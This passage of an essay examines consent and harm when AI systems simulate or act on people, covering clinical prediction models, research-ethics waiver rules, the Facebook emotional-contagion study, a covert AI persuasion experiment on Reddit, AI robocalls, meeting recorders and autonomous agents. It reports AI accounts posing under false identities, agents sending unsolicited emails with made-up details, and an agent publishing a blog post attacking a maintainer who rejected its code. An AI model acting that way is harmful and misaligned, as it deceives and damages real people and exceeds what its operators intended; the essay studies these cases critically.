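Only the volunteers clearly pass. The colleague's persona fails only on consent, so the principle gives the same result as the consent rule in the case where the two rules differ most.

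The consent condition is probably too strict for people who died long ago. A museum could never get Marie Curie's agreement to a clearly labelled chatbot that explains her experiments, yet few people would think the chatbot wrongs her. The value condition excludes too little, because even a cruel joke has some value to the person who enjoys it.

The fifth condition is the most original, but it is hard to apply. It explains why a man should not send his duplicate to his daughter's wedding, even if he has agreed and everyone knows it is a duplicate. Whether a routine work meeting requires the real person depends on what happens there. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer whose duplicate attends meetings for her and accepts deadlines she would have questioned.

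### Predicting instead of asking

A simulation can also replace a conversation that should have included the real person. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic that builds a model of Diego, a patient with depression, from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. Staff test treatment options on the model before changing his treatment. Diego says that involving his family would harm him, but the model predicts that it would help.

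Diego's therapist might start to treat his disagreement as a symptom. The prediction can even be self-fulfilling. If the model predicts that Diego will stop coming, staff may become more guarded with him, and he may stop coming because he trusts them less. A model can also predict behaviour correctly but give the wrong reason for it, for example by attributing missed appointments to low motivation when the patient has no reliable transport, which staff could quickly learn by asking him.

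Better predictions would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants to introduce night shifts and simulates everyone's reaction instead of asking. If the simulations are 90% accurate, the company misjudges 100 people. If they are perfect, it knows who would object, but the objectors still haven't had a chance to refuse, bargain for more pay or suggest another rota. The employees might also have changed one another's minds in a meeting.

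Some simulations make it easier to consult people. A researcher can try out a confusing questionnaire on simulated respondents before taking up real people's time, and a therapist can practise a difficult explanation before giving it to Diego. Park and colleagues say that their results do not establish that simulations can or should replace human participants. A reasonable rule would require institutions to ask the real person, if she can answer, before a simulation of her affects any decision about her. The recruiter who rejects an applicant after a mock interview with her persona would break this rule.

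Bonagiri and colleagues also want separate permissions for collecting data, modelling someone's mind, running simulations, acting on the results and sharing them. Diego could then let his clinic simulate treatments but refuse to let an insurer use the same model to estimate whether he will take his medication. Letting the clinic store his records would not count as agreeing to any of these uses. But a patient in a crisis may agree to everything without reading it, as people do with cookie banners.

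The same risk exists in private life. After a few rehearsals, the user in the running example might conclude that the colleague would never accept an apology and decide not to offer one. The colleague would then lose the apology, and the chance to respond to it, because of the output of a model built from her old posts.

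## Experiments and AI agents that act on people

The colleague never hears from her persona, but other AI systems reach people directly, by phoning them, writing to them or changing what they read. Researchers who experiment on people have worked for decades under rules that require both consent and limits on harm.

In the United States these rules grew out of the Belmont Report (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979). A national commission wrote it after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as autonomous agents and protecting those who are less able to decide for themselves. The requirement of informed consent comes from this principle. Beneficence means not harming people, and maximizing a study's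 possible benefits while minimizing its possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

The commission accepted that researchers could withhold information from participants if the study truly needed it, the hidden risks were no more than minimal, and the researchers had a plan to explain themselves afterwards where appropriate. But it warned them not to confuse studies that disclosure would ruin with studies that it would only make less convenient.

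### When researchers may skip consent

The Common Rule, which covers research that most US federal agencies conduct or fund, turns these principles into regulations. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), a committee called an institutional review board can waive consent altogether, but only if it puts on record that a study meets five conditions:

1. taking part exposes people to minimal risk at most;
2. researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
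3. if it uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably carry it out with material that does not identify people;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare; and
5. the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

The condition about identifiable information is fairly new. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces the older version, which does not include it.

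Low risk is not enough for a waiver. A researcher who could easily ask for consent has to ask, however safe the study is.

*Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, a guide from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, defines risk as minimal when the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The center takes "daily life" to mean the life of an average person, not the subject's own. Otherwise researchers could expose people in violent neighbourhoods to dangers that nobody else would have to accept.

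A standard based on daily life changes as daily life does. Twenty years ago, few people had argued online with a machine posing as a human. If such arguments become an everyday annoyance, an experiment that draws people into them will count as less risky, even though its subjects haven't consented.

The review board, not the researchers, makes these decisions. It must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. Even if every participant has signed a consent form, the board must also judge whether a study's risks are reasonable given its expected benefits.

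### A week of altered news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, and two academic colleagues wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read one another's posts. The software hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For the comparison groups, the software hid posts at random.

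Segelken and Shackford (2014) report that the effect worked in both directions. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use more negative words themselves, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. But the effects were tiny:

| What Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
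| Negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

The largest of these effects is one word in a thousand, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Since the average user wrote fewer than 200 words that week, that is about one fewer positive word for every five or six people. The software also counted words without regard to context, so "not happy" added to the positive total.

The results caused an outcry when they came out in 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes two main complaints, that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that nobody outside the company had properly reviewed the study. The researchers had written that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to "informed consent for this research". According to Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project*, the policy let the company use people's data for "internal operations", defined to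 include testing and research. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added the word "research" in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

The clause is about what Facebook does with information it has received from users, so it would not have covered the experiment even if the word had been there all along. Nothing in it suggests that the company might make someone's feed gloomier to see whether her mood worsens.

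Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. The journal that published the study later printed an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

The consent rule forbids the experiment, while the harm rule probably allows it, judging by the averages. But an average can hide harm to a few people. If 5% of the roughly 155,000 people in the group that saw fewer positive posts were depressed, that is 7,750 people, and the study could not have detected whether a handful of them became seriously worse.

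The best defence of Facebook is that its software was already choosing which posts people saw. The company could have permanently hidden sad posts from everyone without asking anyone or learning anything. The legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for cases where people accept either of two untested policies but object to an experiment that compares them. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the experiment, but not to someone who thinks users should have had a say in how Facebook chose their posts. Kramer conceded that the benefits of the research "may not have justified all of this anxiety".

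### Fake people on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose mind changes awards the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly entered AI-written comments in these debates. In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they describe how the system worked:

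1. A model filtered out posts that needed recent knowledge.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received a profile of its writer. The third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
3. For the profile, a model read the writer's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
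4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner by comparing them in pairs.
5. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes, so that it would look natural.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released, and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person. These claims ranged from mundane ones, such as working in tech, to the trauma stories, and all of them were false.

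The comments seem to have been very persuasive:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the user | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped the 583 that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies annoyed them, the AI's reported success rate is too high. The human figure also covers everyone who replied to a post, including people who made little effort. And a delta is a polite public gesture, so any change of mind it reflects may not last a week.

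The table also matters for the study's ethics, because profiling strangers was the most intrusive part and raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The researchers lied to the model they used to profile users. In their prompt, which 404 Media printed in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though none of them had. This is a clear example of why a requester's word is poor evidence of a subject's consent.

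### Who approved the Zurich study

The researchers state in their draft that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university gave 404 Media a different account. It said the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The researchers did not follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, so in effect the researchers decided for themselves. An American review board, by contrast, can refuse permission for a study within its remit.

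It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Yet the moderators reported that the university had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning.

The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also noted that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views. "None of the comments advocate for harmful positions," they wrote, in a reply that the AI Incident Database quotes.

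The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators made it public on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the site had already shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts, which means hiding an account's posts without telling its owner. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

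### Did the users invite it?

The consent rule forbids the Zurich study, though the researchers had a better argument than Facebook did. People who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, so they have consented to some attempts to change their minds. But the forum's ban on undisclosed AI is strong evidence that their consent does not cover arguments from a machine with a made-up past. They also invited people to say what they thought, which an account with an invented trauma was not doing.

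It is less clear whether the experiment broke the harm rule. Most users got the kind of argument they had asked for, and some found it useful. The university told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were "minimal". The information scientist Casey Fiesler disagreed, writing that deceiving people in online communities without consent is not low-risk. A rape survivor might have told her own story to an account that claimed to be another survivor, then learned in April that an AI had written the account's comments.

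The experiment may also have harmed the forum as a whole. Retraction Watch reported that Sarah Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. A loss of trust would affect even members who never saw one of the comments, and it would be hard to trace to any single comment. Gilbert and two colleagues later called the experiment unethical in a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*).

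The American waiver conditions did not bind either team, but they are a useful test of both studies.

| Condition | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | probably met | doubtful, because of the trauma stories |
| Not practicable without a waiver | doubtful | doubtful |
| Not practicable without identifiable information | not yet a condition in 2012 | not met for the profiling, since the AI did about as well without it |
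| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | disputed | hard to meet, since the study broke rules that members relied on |
| Information afterwards | not met | met, through the moderators |

### Could they have asked?

The waiver of consent depends most on whether asking for it was practicable. Later studies have tested AI persuasion on people who agreed to take part, though the researchers withheld some information from them.

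*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants gave informed consent and then talked to either a person or an AI without being told which. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the AI had a hidden incentive, which the researchers revealed to participants at the end. So for some purposes, people can consent to a study without being told everything in advance, if they know that some information may be withheld.

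In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the experiment closest to everyday life. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants had agreed to join a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information, but not on what topic.

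The secret arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret arguments had a smaller effect partly because the chatbot rarely found a chance to make them, and it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade.

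This does not prove that the Zurich team could have asked for consent. People in the later study knew they were talking to a chatbot, and Velez and colleagues admit that knowing about the study may have affected the result. Nobody has found a way to get people's consent and also study how they behave when they suspect nothing. Asking also brings in few people. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, and those who joined were more interested in politics than most.

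But the Zurich team had options between full disclosure and none. The moderators had worked with researchers before and told Retraction Watch they were happy to help those who asked first. If they had agreed, the forum could have told members that some accounts would be AI over the next six months and let them opt out. The warning would have made people more suspicious and perhaps lowered the 18%. That is the kind of inconvenience the Belmont commission had in mind, and it might have made the results more useful, since people now normally expect bots. The team could also have tried its arguments on simulated users first, though this would not have shown how real people react.

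### Phone calls and meetings

No ethics board reviews the AI systems that companies use to phone customers or record meetings. American law already requires consent for some of these calls and recordings.

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on robocalls. A caller who uses one to ring a mobile or home phone needs the prior consent of the person who answers, except in emergencies and a few other exempt cases. If the caller lacks that consent, the person can sue without proving any loss, for $500 a call or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose.

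The FCC's ruling protects the person who receives the call, regardless of whose voice the caller imitates. It would have applied even if Biden had recorded his permission. The firm that cloned its financial adviser's voice would therefore need the agreement of its 400 clients as well as his. They may have given it already, because the FCC has long treated giving out a phone number as permission for ordinary calls to it, though marketing calls need written consent.

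Still, a client who gave her number to a human adviser may not have meant to hear from his AI clone. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to mention AI when they ask for consent. The Supreme Court has since held that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a court could still decide that an AI voice is not "artificial" under that law.

Meeting recorders, which join video calls, transcribe them and write summaries, again raise the problem of the absent subject. In August 2025 a Californian named Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, alleging that its software recorded a call he was on, although he had no Otter account, and that the company uses such recordings to train its models. In December 2025 an Illinois woman sued a competitor, Fireflies.AI, alleging that it collected her voiceprint during a meeting someone else had set up.

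Federal wiretapping law generally lets one participant consent to a recording for everyone, so the person requesting it can decide alone. California requires all participants in a confidential conversation to agree, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation even if they suffered no damage. A harmless recording can therefore be legal under federal law but illegal in California.

A company might reply that anyone can see its recorder in the list of participants and object. Someone who notices it and stays has arguably agreed to a transcript, but she has not agreed to let the company train a model on her voice if nobody told her about that. She may also have little choice about staying if her manager called the meeting.

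A recorder needs permission when a colleague with a notepad does not, because a recording keeps every careless sentence exactly and the company that makes the recorder gets a copy. The colleague's notes are in the colleague's own words, and people know they are unreliable. The user in the running example could also build a much better persona from ten recorded meetings than from a few public posts.

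### Emails and a hostile blog post

In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, several AI agents share a group chat, have their own computers and email accounts, and pursue goals that the organisers set. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent an effusive thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Pike was furious. The programmer Simon Willison worked out that the agent had found the address in the public record of a code change.

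According to the organisers, agents in the Village had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information, and few arrived because the agents had invented most of the addresses. After Pike's complaint, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The project wanted a human contributor who understood the code. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of guarding his territory out of insecurity. An anonymous person who later claimed to run the agent said they had not told it to write the post and had not read it before it was published. The news site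 Ars Technica then retracted an article about the affair because it contained AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

The consent rule forbids the blog post, but it would also let any maintainer veto a fair complaint from a contributor. The harm rule gives a better reason to object. After Shambaugh, a volunteer, refused its code, the agent attacked his reputation with guesses about his motives. He responded calmly in public, but someone with an embarrassing past, or with an employer who believes what it finds online, could have lost much more.

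A human contributor who wrote the same post would have put their own name and reputation at risk. Here, nobody's reputation was at risk before the operator came forward, and even then the operator stayed anonymous. Operators also cannot rely on an agent to hold back when its target is real. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that telling a model its target was real did not reduce its attacks.

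### Why a first email needs no permission

People write to strangers all the time without asking first. A student emails a professor, a widow writes to her husband's old friends, and the user in the running example could email the colleague. A rule requiring prior consent would defeat itself, since asking for permission to write is already writing. It would also do little for the recipient, who can delete an email in a second. Most people are glad that others can reach them and accept some unwanted messages in return.

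These reasons apply whether an agent or a person writes the email, but an agent can send more emails. Writing to a stranger takes a person effort, so people don't do it unless they have some hope of an answer.

Some invented numbers show how much the effort matters. Suppose a useful reply is worth *g* minutes to the sender, the chance of getting one is *p*, and each email costs the sender *s* minutes. Sending it is worthwhile when

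*p* × *g* > *s*, which is the same as *p* > *s* / *g*.

Let a reply be worth two hours, and let every recipient spend a minute reading.

| | A person writes | An agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's time per email | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Lowest chance of a reply that makes it worth sending | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Strangers' reading time for each reply, at that chance | 12 minutes | 20 hours |

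In the last column, recipients lose a total of twenty hours so that the sender can get a reply worth two hours to the sender. Each recipient loses at most a minute, so a harm test has to be based on the total, as with the many slightly wrong imitations of the historian. A developer can protect recipients without requiring anyone's consent in advance by limiting how many strangers an agent may contact.

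How much a message disturbs each recipient matters too. A phone call can interrupt dinner, but people can read an email later. American law roughly reflects this difference. It requires prior consent for AI-voiced calls but lets companies send marketing emails until the recipient opts out. European law generally requires consent for marketing emails to individuals as well. Pike's thank-you note was not marketing, so neither law would clearly have covered it.

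Deception is a stronger reason for treating agents differently, because people decide how to respond partly based on who is writing. A charity worker may spend an hour carefully answering a curious student's question but ignore the same question from an experiment. An agent that poses as the student gets that hour by deceiving the worker, even if it sends only one email. Anthropic's rules against deceiving the people Claude addresses would forbid this, and a line at the top of the email saying that an AI wrote it would largely solve the problem.

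Messages sent in a user's name are harder to judge. If ChatGPT texts the user's sister to cancel dinner, she will assume that her brother typed the message, and it hardly matters that he didn't. It matters more if the message offers sympathy after her miscarriage. She would probably want to know that he hadn't written it, though he would probably prefer that she not find out.

People who do not want to hear from agents at all still need a way to refuse. Pike could complain to the AI Village because it had a name and organisers who read his complaint, but he cannot do that with every hobbyist who runs an agent. A shared register would help, like the American Do Not Call list, which telemarketers have to check before calling anyone. It would work only for operators who check it, and others could use it to find addresses that somebody reads.
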